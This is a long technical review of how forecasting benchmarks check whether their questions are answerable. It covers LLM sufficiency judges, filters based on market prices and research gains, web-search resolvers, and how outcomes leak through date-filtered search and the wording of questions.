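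The closest thing to a test of such a judge is *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026), which used factual questions. It ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on GPT-6 Luna with six datasets. Some pairs matched evidence that supported an answer with similar evidence that didn't, for example by replacing a necessary passage with one on a related topic. Other pairs kept the passage and changed the question. The score was how often the model rated the sufficient side higher, counting ties as half. The model averaged 0.784, while guessing would score 0.5.

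This figure is easier to compare with the earlier 93% than it looks. Suppose a judge that answers only yes or no accepts a share $a$ of the sufficient sets and a share $b$ of the insufficient ones. Its score on the pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2},$$

which is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of evidence. In Joren and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro was about 93% accurate on both kinds. The newer model's lower score therefore probably reflects harder examples, in which the insufficient evidence closely resembles the sufficient evidence.

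GPT-6 Luna gave both sides the same verdict in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and these ties account for most of its lost accuracy. It seldom rated the worse evidence higher, but it often failed to detect that information was missing.

It did worst, at 0.676, on NeoQA, which uses invented news stories. NeoQA is the closest of the six datasets to a forecasting benchmark, because each question comes with up to 120 news articles. When Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs where both sides had the same number of supporting articles, the score fell to 0.567, barely better than guessing.

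A rough calculation shows how errors of this size could affect Forecast-Dojo. It assumes that the benchmark's judge is right 78.4% of the time on both sufficient and insufficient evidence, and it ignores the events removed for leaks. For 230 of the 378 evaluation events to pass, about 261 must have had sufficient evidence. The judge would have kept about 205 of those and about 25 of the others. So about 11% of the events in the benchmark would lack sufficient evidence, and about 56 of the 148 rejected events (38%) would have had enough. The instruction to choose the lower verdict when in doubt should make the judge keep fewer events with insufficient evidence but reject more with sufficient evidence. Nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on forecasting questions, so it could be higher or lower than 78.4%.

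Other research also suggests that models have trouble recognizing when evidence is missing. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a fact-checking contest in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence. In its own experiments, the paper uses human annotations rather than a model to judge sufficiency. Evidence counts as sufficient if it includes a complete set of the passages that annotators marked as necessary. For a forecast, people might disagree about which passages are necessary.

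Li and colleagues' sufficiency figures also come from models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the evidence after seeing the correct answer, and GPT-6 Sol settled their disagreements. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues mention human checks showing that estimates made without the answer are too unreliable for deciding when to stop searching. But they say in the appendix that they report no human sufficiency labels, so readers can't assess how strong that evidence is.

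A proper test for forecasting would need difficult examples of insufficient evidence, because articles about an unrelated topic are too easy to recognize. On one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. When people had written unanswerable questions about the same passage, the score fell to 0.573. A similarly difficult example for a merger question would leave out every report of the regulator's lawsuit but keep the profiles of the two companies. A good judge should then change its verdict from sufficient to insufficient, unless the remaining articles still support a better forecast than the base rate.

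## Do price movements, disagreement or gains from research show that a question is answerable?

Checking articles for missing evidence is slow for people and error-prone for language models. Some benchmark builders instead look at how forecasters behave. If useful evidence exists, research should change forecasts and improve their scores, and prediction market prices should move as news appears.

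### Screening for questions that reward research

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* used language-model agents with web search to write questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of that year. The agents wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents then checked each question.

One check used the screening instructions from the first section, which favor questions where research should change the forecast. They also require that the outcome not be nearly certain and that two good forecasters could differ by 20 percentage points or more without either being clearly wrong. Agents rated questions "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and only those rated "great" passed. Further checks covered whether the question was ambiguous and whether an agent could resolve it later. After these checks and the removal of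 duplicates, 1,499 questions (11%) remained. The paper does not report how many failed each check, so the 11% is weak evidence of how many were answerable.

Hindsight could not affect this screening because the events had not happened yet, but the agents had to predict whether more research would help, and the paper's quality figures don't show how often they were right. Its estimate that 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous is about resolvability. The expert forecasters who rated 149 questions called 25 of them (17%) trivial or otherwise uninteresting, a category that could include both questions with obvious answers and questions that nobody could research.

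The models' scores are more informative. Since 29% of the questions resolved Yes, always forecasting 29% would score about 0.21 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. Five combinations of models scored between 0.134 and 0.179 after researching the questions. Some of that advantage may come from general knowledge, and the paper includes no test without research. According to the paper, questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. A model could use this pattern to beat the overall base rate without research.

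It does test additional research on 500 of the questions. For each, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Adding the results to the original research improved the final forecaster's score from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The agents also gathered the additional material two days later, so more recent news may explain part of the gain. Even if the extra research produced all of it, an average over 500 questions doesn't show which ones benefited.

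### What disagreement measures

Disagreement can be a sign of useful evidence if forecasters have read different things. One who has found the report of a regulator's lawsuit may give a blocked merger 50%, while another who missed it says 10%. But when forecasters share the same record, there is only one best probability, $p^*$. For $n$ forecasts $q_i$ with average $\bar{q}$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i-p^*)^2 = (\bar{q}-p^*)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i-\bar{q})^2.$$

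The left side is the forecasters' average loss from not forecasting $p^*$, and the last term is the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters differ by 20 points, the variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so they lose at least 0.01 on average, whatever probability the evidence supports. Disagreement over the same record is therefore a sign of error. It doesn't show that the question is answerable, because people can also make errors about a coin toss.

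Agreement among forecasters doesn't show that evidence is lacking, either. Everyone who reads about the merger lawsuit might settle on 50%, and everyone who reads a central bank committee's promises might settle on 97%. Both questions are answerable, but the screening instructions would exclude the rate question as too certain and might exclude the merger question for lack of disagreement. Room for disagreement is a better guide to whether a question can separate good forecasters from weaker ones than to whether it is answerable.

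Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, used 1,417 of the same questions to build Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), in which agents search a fixed collection of about 15 million web documents. To check that the questions were difficult but tractable, they chose 200 on which an earlier model had scored badly and varied between runs. They then ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each:

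| Runs on the correct side of 50% | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 89 |
| 1 to 7 | 75 |
| All 8 | 36 |

They take the 75 split results as a sign that the questions are tractable. But an agent that found nothing useful might also give forecasts close to 50%, which would fall on either side by chance. If each run were equally likely to fall on either side, eight runs would split on more than 99% of questions. The standard deviation of the forecasts for a question averaged only 8 points, so some splits may be between forecasts such as 46% and 54%.

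For the remaining questions, Liptay and colleagues list three explanations that they cannot tell apart: the collection lacked the crucial information, the question was too hard for the agent, or an unlikely outcome happened. Unlikely outcomes are probably overrepresented among the 89 questions that every run got wrong, because these questions were chosen partly for their poor earlier scores.

Forecasters can also disagree because they weigh the same facts differently. One BTF-2 question asked whether a Nigerian lecturers' union would start a new national strike lasting at least a week. The Opus agent gave this a 72% probability, largely because the union's president had threatened "no going back". A stronger forecaster that Liptay and colleagues built gave it 30%, and no such strike followed. The Opus agent had read that the union would meet before deciding, but left this out of its final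 analysis.

Averaging forecasts shows how much of the disagreement in BTF-2 was error. The four individual runs that Liptay and colleagues list had a mean score of about 0.138, while the average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125. If these are the same four, then by the formula above (with the outcome in place of $p^*$), the difference of 0.013 is due entirely to the spread between their forecasts. Researchers could test whether such a spread comes from evidence or judgment by giving each agent all the articles that the agents found and checking whether their forecasts converge.

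### Forecast-Dojo's market filters

Ye and colleagues filtered Polymarket events by trading history before asking a language model to judge the evidence. Every event had to span at least eight days and trade actively on most of them. For a yes-or-no event, that meant at least six trades and 200 shares on 80% of days, with no more than three quiet days in a row. This activity test reduced the candidates for evaluation from 7,590 to 423, and tests of uncertainty and price movement then reduced them to 378.

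Active trading makes prices more meaningful, but a question that few people trade can still have plenty of evidence. When an event has several options, the test result also depends on which option wins, because the test counts only trades in that option. If a long shot that few people traded wins an election, the event may fail the test, although it would have passed if the favorite had won.

The uncertainty test is more likely to keep events with surprising outcomes, because it uses the price of the outcome that eventually happened. It averages the negative logarithm of that price and requires at least 0.05, so an event fails if the price was typically above about 95%. Suppose 100 markets all hold steady at 97% for one outcome, and this is the right probability. In 97 cases that outcome happens and the event fails the test. In the other three, the eventual outcome had a price of only 3%,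 so the event passes.

The movement test uses the daily changes in the eventual outcome's price, $\Delta_t$:

$$V = \sum_t |\Delta_t|, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_t \Delta_t}{\sum_t |\Delta_t|}.$$

$V$ is the total distance that the price moved. $C$ is the net movement toward the true outcome as a share of that total, so it runs from −1 to 1. An event passes if the price moved at all and either $C$ is at least 0.20 or $V$ is at least 0.50. These price histories are invented:

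| Price of the eventual outcome | V | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 | −1 | Dropped |
| Rises steadily from 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 1 | Kept |
| Rises from 0.50 to 0.80, then falls to 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.08 | Kept |
| Stays at 0.50 | 0 | Undefined | Dropped |

The same market can pass or fail depending on how it resolves. Suppose the price of Yes falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.45. The market fails if it resolves Y​es, but passes if it resolves No, because the price of No has risen from 0.40 to 0.55. If 45% was the right final probability, about 45 of every 100 such markets resolve Yes and are removed, and the remaining markets all resolve No. Removing outcomes that go against the price trend makes the news behind the trend look more reliable than it was. Such outcomes still pass after large price swings, because a high $V$ is enough to pass.

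This example assumes that the price history ends before the result is known, but Ye and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude the closing day. If the history includes a final jump from 0.45 to nearly 1, $V$ rises above 0.50 and the surprising event isn't removed. The effect on the benchmark is limited either way, because the uncertainty and movement tests together removed only 45 of the 423 evaluation events.

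Even without this bias, price movement would be an unreliable sign of evidence. Prices move when information arrives during trading, but the first price already reflects what people knew beforehand. If the regulator sued before the market opened, the market on the contested merger might stay at 50% throughout and fail the test, even though the lawsuit makes the question answerable.

Meaningless price movements can also pass. An average change of one point a day adds up to a $V$ of 0.50 after 50 days. Over eight days, seven random changes of equal size give a $C$ of at least 0.20 whenever five or more go toward the eventual outcome, which happens 23% of the time. If someone at the regulator trades on an unannounced decision, the price moves without any public evidence. Forecast-Dojo's later evidence check should catch some of these cases.

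*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) filters questions by market price while they are still open, so the filter does not depend on the outcome. It drops markets priced below 10% or above 90%. This excludes questions that look nearly certain, but a market on a fair coin toss would still pass.

### Comparing forecasts with and without research

A more direct approach is to test whether research improves scores. Ye and colleagues ran 12 models on Forecast-Dojo's 230 evaluation events, once without tools and once with news search, full articles and a program for calculations. The tools improved every model's Brier score, by between 0.096 and 0.197 on the 0-to-2 scale. Four of the models show the range:

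| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 |

Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771, and the market scored 0.498. The market's better score suggests that the models missed useful information or used it badly, but traders may have known things that weren't in the news collection.

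The timing of the improvement also suggests that the evidence caused it. As the first section described, scores improved from 0.670 to 0.606 over an event's life with tools but barely changed without them, and they improved most when the models had recorded the most new evidence. Ye and colleagues measured new evidence by counting dated entries in the other models' notebooks. The quarter of intervals between forecasts with the most new evidence averaged about four or more entries per model, and the quarter with the least averaged fewer than about 1.5. This measure misses anything that no model found. A question can still be answerable when little new evidence appears, because the earlier articles remain available.

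These results are good evidence that the events are answerable as a group, but they are averages over questions that had passed both the market filters and the evidence check. Ye and colleagues report no scores for the rejected events, so the results don't show that the filters separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The filters may also have exaggerated the improvement over time, because the movement test favors events whose prices moved toward the truth, and Ye and colleagues chose forecast dates partly for large price changes.

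A model's forecast without research may also be worse than the base rate. Suppose a model gives heads 90% before reading anything, then reads about fair coins and changes its forecast to 50%. Its expected score on the 0-to-1 scale improves from 0.41 to 0.25. That gain of 0.16 is as large as the value of the evidence in the merger example, although the model learned nothing about this toss. On Forecast-Dojo, four of the 12 models scored worse without tools than they would have by assigning equal probabilities.

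Replacing failed answers can increase the apparent gain from research. With tools, gpt-oss-120b gave no usable forecast 19% of the time, and Ye and colleagues replaced those answers with equal probabilities. Equal probabilities score much better than this model's forecasts without tools, so the replacements could account for about 0.02 of its 0.197 gain from using tools.

### When research does not help

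Whether research helps depends on who does it. In BTF-2, Liptay and colleagues compared models that did their own research with models that received the same ready-made summaries and could not search. Lower scores are better, on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Model | Own research | Supplied summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
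| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Liptay and colleagues' breakdown of the scores implies that always forecasting the overall share of Yes answers would score about 0.20, and every model did better than that in both conditions. Opus did clearly better with its own research, and they conclude that it found information missing from the summaries. A benchmark builder who tested only Grok would see no benefit from searching beyond the summaries. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra evidence, because agents that search also get several rounds of reasoning, and technical failures limited Grok's own research to 1,300 of the questions.

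One BTF-2 question shows how an agent can miss available evidence. It asked whether the lower house of Brazil's Congress would pass a long-delayed bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. In its first run, the Opus agent made 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure, and forecast 30%. It failed mainly at searching, since none of the searches mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. In a second run, the agent found the connection but made too little use of it, raising its forecast only to 35%. The stronger forecaster identified the summit as a major incentive and forecast 70%. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

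Expert forecasters reviewed 130 questions on which the Opus agent had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with the stronger forecaster, and found significant errors in strategic reasoning on only 24.

A model's score also depends on which search engine it uses. For ForecastGym, Tao, Li and Fan gave four commercial search services the same initial queries and saved the results every two days while 150 questions were still open. Switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where models were far behind the market, missed public information explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did.

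How much a model gains from search also seems to depend on how much it reads. Across the eight models Wang and colleagues tested, the gain from search correlated strongly with the number of pages a model opened (rank correlation 0.83) but only weakly with how well it forecast without tools (0.24).

Research can fail to help even when a question is answerable. The clearest evidence comes from *Dr-CiK*, whose 279 tasks ask for future values of a series of numbers, such as demand or traffic. The researchers planted useful evidence for every task among misleading documents. When they gave the original background information directly to a forecaster based on Gemini, its error fell from 0.341 to 0.253. When the forecaster relied on research agents instead, four of the five agents raised its error to between 0.566 and 0.649, and those four had found less than 5% of the planted evidence. A filter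 that kept only tasks where these agents' research helped would have rejected the set as a whole, even though every task came with useful evidence. Research may do less harm with ordinary news, which contains fewer documents written to mislead a forecaster.

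## Does finding the answer afterwards show that it could have been foreseen?

The research agents described so far could read only what was public before the information cutoff. Some benchmark builders instead check their questions by letting a model search today's web for the outcome, and drop the questions it can't settle. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call the questions that fail this test "potentially unanswerable". By "unanswerable" they mean that the true answer is hard to establish after the event, or that the recorded answer is wrong. The test therefore checks whether a question can be resolved, and a question can pass it even if no useful evidence existed beforehand.

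Researchers often use models to look up outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated yes-or-no questions from news articles. Most such questions resolve Yes, so they had a model swap in other people or organizations. Because the article might then no longer contain the answer, they checked each outcome with the search service Perplexity and found errors in fewer than 5% of the answers. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent looks up what happened and scores each forecast against it. Both papers use these lookups to get correct answers for scoring. Chandak and colleagues also used their lookups to decide which questions to keep.

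### From 744,963 candidates to 52,183 questions

OpenForesight, the training set that Chandak and colleagues built, contains open-ended questions, so the forecaster has to come up with the answer instead of choosing from a list. One question is which US state will be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms (Louisiana). The researchers collected 248,321 articles from five news outlets, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions about each. Every question had a short answer copied from its article. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, did most of the filtering:

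| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Keep forward-looking questions that the article settles | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or remove questions that reveal their answer | 150,500 |
| Filter by type of answer, mainly to remove numbers | 62,279 |
| Remove questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

The first check removed 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not settle the question unambiguously. No step tested whether earlier news would have helped a forecaster. The instructions for writing questions asked for outcomes that someone could reasonably have predicted, but the instructions for the later checks did not. Llama 4 Maverick, which picked the best question, was told to treat a question as valid for forecasting if it was about the future and left at least one day before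 resolution. A question asked on Friday about who will win Saturday's raffle would meet that standard, even though the winner is random.

Chandak and colleagues tested the finished set by giving Qwen3-32B each question with its source article, and the model answered 95% correctly. Like ForecastQA's hidden-article test, this shows that the articles contain the answers. It doesn't even show that the answers are true, because each recorded answer came from the same article. If the article misnamed the raffle winner, a model that copied the mistake would count as correct.

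### What the training experiment can show

The filters did make the data more useful for training. Chandak and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on three versions of the data with identical settings:

| Training data | Effect on forecasts |
|---|---|
| 30,000 questions with no filtering | Worse than before training |
| 30,000 questions with only revealed answers removed | Better than before training |
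| 10,000 questions with every filter applied | Best of the three |

*OpenForecaster*, the researchers' own summary of the project, attributes the harm from unfiltered data to the roughly 40% of questions whose text contained the answer. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, also explains that such questions teach the model shortcuts. This explains the first row, but not the difference between the second and third rows.

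That difference may not be due only to the removal of questions that nobody could have forecast, because several filters changed at once. The 10,000 questions, all from *Forbes*, had also passed the checks for ambiguity, answer type and date, and each was the best from its article. If the larger sets had three questions per article, 30,000 questions would cover only 10,000 articles, so the larger sets may not have included more events. The researchers measured the results on only 207 questions from *The Guardian*. At an accuracy of around 20%, the 95% margin of error on each result is 5 to 6 percentage points, although comparing models on the same questions usually reduces the uncertainty.

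Chandak and colleagues applied the web-search filter only to their test set, so it played no part in this experiment. To find out whether answerability matters for training, they would need to train on equal numbers of questions from the same outlets, with and without a separate evidence check, and compare the results.

### How the search filter worked

For the test set, Chandak and colleagues used a stronger model, o4-mini-high, to write 1,000 questions from five other outlets, about events between May and August 2025. They then ran xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with a search tool five times on each question. According to the paper's appendix, they kept a question only if most of the five runs gave the recorded answer. This removed 15% of the questions.

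A question could fail because its recorded answer was wrong, it had more than one right answer, or the only report of the answer was hard to find. If each run had an independent 30% chance of finding an obscure report, the question would pass only 16% of the time, even though its answer was on record. At 70%, it would pass 84% of the time. The 15% that failed are therefore a mixture of bad questions and unsuccessful searches.

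The filter is at least hard to pass by luck, since a model that finds nothing will rarely guess the right name. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would pass half the time.

News outlets sometimes report an event late, so Chandak and colleagues then used Grok to search for the earliest date on which each question could have been resolved. For about 30% of the questions, that date was more than a month from the recorded one. They removed the questions that had actually resolved before May 2025, which left 64%, and reviewed those by hand to reach the final 302.

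The manual review removed about 340 questions if the 64% is a share of the original 1,000, or about 240 if it is a share of the 850 that had passed the search filter. Either way, it removed far more than the search filter did. The reviewers rejected questions that had several correct answers, had an outcome that was only planned, were of purely local interest or were about things already known. ForecastQA's check requires that the answer not be certain in advance and that earlier evidence make an educated guess possible. The reviewers' last rule covers the first requirement, but none of their rules covers the second. Rejecting local questions probably removed some that had little earlier coverage, but only as a side effect. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, based their evidence check for Forecast-Dojo only on articles from before the resolution.

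### The name of the next pope

One question that passed every filter and entered the final test set is what name the new pope will take on his election on May 8, 2025. Anyone with a search engine can now find the answer, Leo XIV. But Chandak and colleagues gave forecasters only articles published at least a month before the resolution date, when Pope Francis was still alive. The question was unanswerable then, because nobody knew who would succeed him and a new pope chooses his own name. A forecaster could do little more than state the base rate, which is how often popes have chosen each name.

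OpenForecaster 8B, the model that Chandak and colleagues trained on OpenForesight, answered "Pius" with a probability of 10%. Their version of the Brier score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. A forecaster who gives an answer the probability $q$ scores $2q - q^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2,$$

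which is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A name with a 10% chance is therefore worth at most 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for expressing no confidence at all. Questions like this pull the average score of even an ideal forecaster toward zero.

The test set may contain many such questions. When Chandak and colleagues examined the model's wrong answers, they most often found that the retrieved articles lacked the information it needed. In another example, the model had to name an AI voice service that the actress Donna D'Errico was about to launch, but none of the retrieved articles mentioned her. It guessed "Donna Voice", but the service was called "Call Donna D."

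However, the model saw only five short passages per question, so the missing evidence may have been elsewhere in the record. Sometimes the model also had enough information to give a better answer. Asked when New York City would certify the results of its June 24 mayoral primary, it reasoned that certification usually takes two to six weeks, which would be between July 8 and August 5, but then answered August 15. The correct date was July 15, which is within that range.

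Retrieval results give better evidence than the search filter that many of these questions are answerable. On the *Guardian* questions, retrieved passages improved accuracy by 9 to 18% across models, although some passages may already have reported the outcome. Chandak and colleagues could have tested the search filter similarly by comparing how much earlier articles helped on the questions it kept and those it removed. Widely reported events often have more coverage beforehand, so the filter may well remove some unanswerable questions by accident.

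### When nobody reports the result

The opposite mistake is to remove a question because no record of its outcome survives, even though forecasters could have answered it. Strict rules like those in *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) make this more likely. The benchmark tests whether models can think of smaller questions whose answers would change the forecast for a larger one from Polymarket. For example, one larger question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by December 31, and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect.

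A newly model-generated question has no recorded answer, so another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches a news service for one. Under its instructions, it may not guess or infer the answer. The evidence must match the resolution criteria exactly, and the event must have a reliable date within the allowed period. If any doubt remains, the model must declare the question unresolvable. By contrast, OpenForesight's search filter checks only whether Grok's answer matches the recorded one, so a question can pass if Grok infers the answer correctly.

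Dai and colleagues checked about 20 questions from each of eight models by hand and agreed with both the outcome and the date in 92.6% of cases. Of the 2,344 questions from all eight models, 192 (8%) could not be resolved. The researchers examined 50 of these and found that in half, the necessary data were unavailable or not detailed enough. In 32%, nobody could reliably observe whether the event had happened, and in 18% the event or the data came too late.

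One of the unresolvable questions was whether Phantom, a crypto wallet, would earn more than $200,000 in revenue on a particular day. Live dashboards show the figure, but news sources don't archive the daily values. Suppose Phantom had earned more than $300,000 every day for the previous month. A forecaster could have been confident of a Yes, but the question would still fail because the resolver could not confirm the answer afterwards.

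External events can have the same effect. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, the three questions that an expert would have thrown out all relied on unavailable data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, which is not evidence of how predictable the figure would have been. The other two were badly designed, because the sources they named did not publish the data.

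A less cautious resolver keeps more questions but makes other errors. The same paper used three Gemini 3 Pro agents to resolve 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 deciding when they disagreed. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have discarded any questions. They tended to accept search result snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source. They also failed on a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents would have had to consult the list itself, because a search that finds no report of new names doesn't show that there were none.

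Even Dai and colleagues' strict rules can't avoid this problem. In their data, 64% of questions resolved No because the event did not happen in time, and there is often no article reporting that. A lack of coverage is good evidence that police made no arrest in the Louvre case, which newspapers followed closely, but poor evidence about a minor procurement notice.

Removing unresolvable questions can change the base rate. One of CruxBench's examples is whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *Time* during a given period. A resolver can confirm a Yes by finding two such covers, but has to check every cover to confirm a No. Suppose the true answer is Yes for 30 of 100 such questions, and the resolver confirms all 30 but only half of the 70 that are No. That leaves 65 questions, of which 46% resolve Yes. A forecaster who correctly gave each of the original questions a 30% chance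 of Yes would look far too pessimistic.

Dai and colleagues give unresolvable questions a score of zero instead of dropping them, so that models can't gain by writing vague questions. This works because they are grading the model that wrote the question. A benchmark for forecasters can't do the same, since a forecast can't be scored without an outcome. OpenForesight mostly avoids the problem because the answers to its questions are names and places that a news article has already reported. But it therefore contains few questions about events that never happened, which make up a large share of what forecasters are asked in practice.

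## How is advance evidence told apart from a leaked answer?

A forecaster, or a judge of whether forecasting was possible, must not see pages published after the event that reveal its outcome. Such a page is more informative than any genuine advance evidence. If it is mistakenly given an early date, the question will look highly answerable even if nobody could have foreseen the result.

A check for sufficient evidence can make contamination worse unless something also screens for leaks, because a leaked answer passes the check too. Suppose 100 of 200 candidate questions have genuine advance evidence and 100 have none, and the source material for 20 questions in each group includes a report of the outcome. A judge that reads everything correctly keeps the 100 questions with genuine evidence and the 20 that have only a leak. The share of questions with a leak rises from 20% (40 of 200) to 33%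 (40 of 120).

There is little difference between an article that strongly indicates the answer and one that leaks it. In Forecast-Dojo, the judge gives its highest rating when articles published before resolution "essentially answer the question", but it must flag the event for removal if an article already states the result.

### Two articles dated June 5

In an invented example, a regulator will vote on a merger on June 20. On June 5, it announces that most of its commissioners intend to block the deal, and a newspaper reports this the same day. Another newspaper publishes a profile of the two companies on June 5. On June 20, it rewrites that page to report that the commissioners have blocked the merger, but leaves the June 5 date unchanged.

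Someone forecasting on June 18 could have read the announcement but not the rewritten profile, because the rewritten text didn't exist yet. Both make a block look very likely, so the strength of the evidence doesn't show which one was available. Wording such as "intend to block" or "have blocked" can help, but a headline such as "Regulator moves to stop merger" would suit either article.

Genuine evidence also sometimes points the wrong way. If commissioners change their minds after one such announcement in ten, a forecaster who says 90% each time will average 0.09 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, while one who reads the results will score close to zero. Supposedly early evidence that is almost never wrong is therefore a warning sign of a leak, although it takes many questions to notice the pattern.

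### Leaks through date-limited search

Many researchers rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January to September 2024. One result was dated January 14 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, limited Google to pages from before each question opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. The language model gpt-oss-120b then rated how much each page revealed about later events:

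| Questions with at least one page that contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

These figures may be too high, because one mistaken rating among 100 pages is enough to count a question as leaked. If the model wrongly found the answer in 0.5% of pages, and the mistakes were independent, it would flag 39% of questions that had no leak. People labeled 134 of the pages, and the model's ratings matched theirs 76% of the time, with most disagreements between neighboring ratings. That sample deliberately included pages at every level, so it doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary pages.

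Pages with early dates leaked later information in several ways. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the cutoff was November 2021. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a box of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

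A page can also reveal an outcome by leaving something out. One question asked whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, and the search returned a detailed CNN timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much leaks improve forecasts. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer, and gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages. Scores are on the 0-to-1 Brier scale:

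| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with major leaks, including the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The large improvement suggests that many of the leaks were real, although the same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times. Leaks accounted for almost all of the fall from 0.244 to 0.108 on these questions, but a benchmark builder who saw only that fall might conclude that research helps and that the questions are answerable.

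The leak-free pages may still have contained useful evidence. The model had to read more than 70 of them at once, and a stronger forecaster might have found something it missed.

Leaks become more common as questions age, because websites have had longer to change their pages. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. A benchmark that uses live search will therefore get easier over time, even if its questions stay the same.

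The order of search results can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. The date had no special link to US politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. An old page can rank highly because of something that happened later, so checking its text for later information won't reveal the leak.

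If later events influence the search ranking, they may lift the one early hint that turned out to matter into the top 15 articles, the only ones the judge reads. Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking pages with word statistics from documents that predate the cutoff. They note that BTF-2 still uses live Google results to order its pages, although agents can read only those in its fixed collection. However, older or simpler ranking methods may miss good evidence that a modern search engine would find.

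### Answers hidden in the question

More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected for OpenForesight contained the answer in their own text. A language model resolved about 90% of these cases by rewriting the revealing passages in more general terms or rejecting the question. The researchers then removed any question that still contained the exact answer. These steps removed only 4% of the selected questions, so the model must have rewritten most of the affected ones.

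An exact search for the answer misses indirect clues. In the question about which state would first require the Ten Commandments in classrooms, a background note that mentioned Governor Jeff Landry would reveal that the answer was Louisiana without naming the state. The search can also remove legitimate information. If a party has announced three finalists for its leadership, a background note listing them includes the winner's name, but anyone forecasting at the time would have known all three.

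The fact that a question has already resolved can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. A model that knows in 2025 that the question has resolved can work out that the answer is No, because the queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. They estimate that at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET's first version were trivial for this reason. The clue doesn't come from an article, so the remedy is to keep only questions that would have resolved by the time researchers collect them, whatever the answer.

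Questions written from news articles can reveal their answers by being too specific. One question in *Are LLMs Prescient?* asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Simple classifiers used clues of this kind to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the paper's benchmark correctly.

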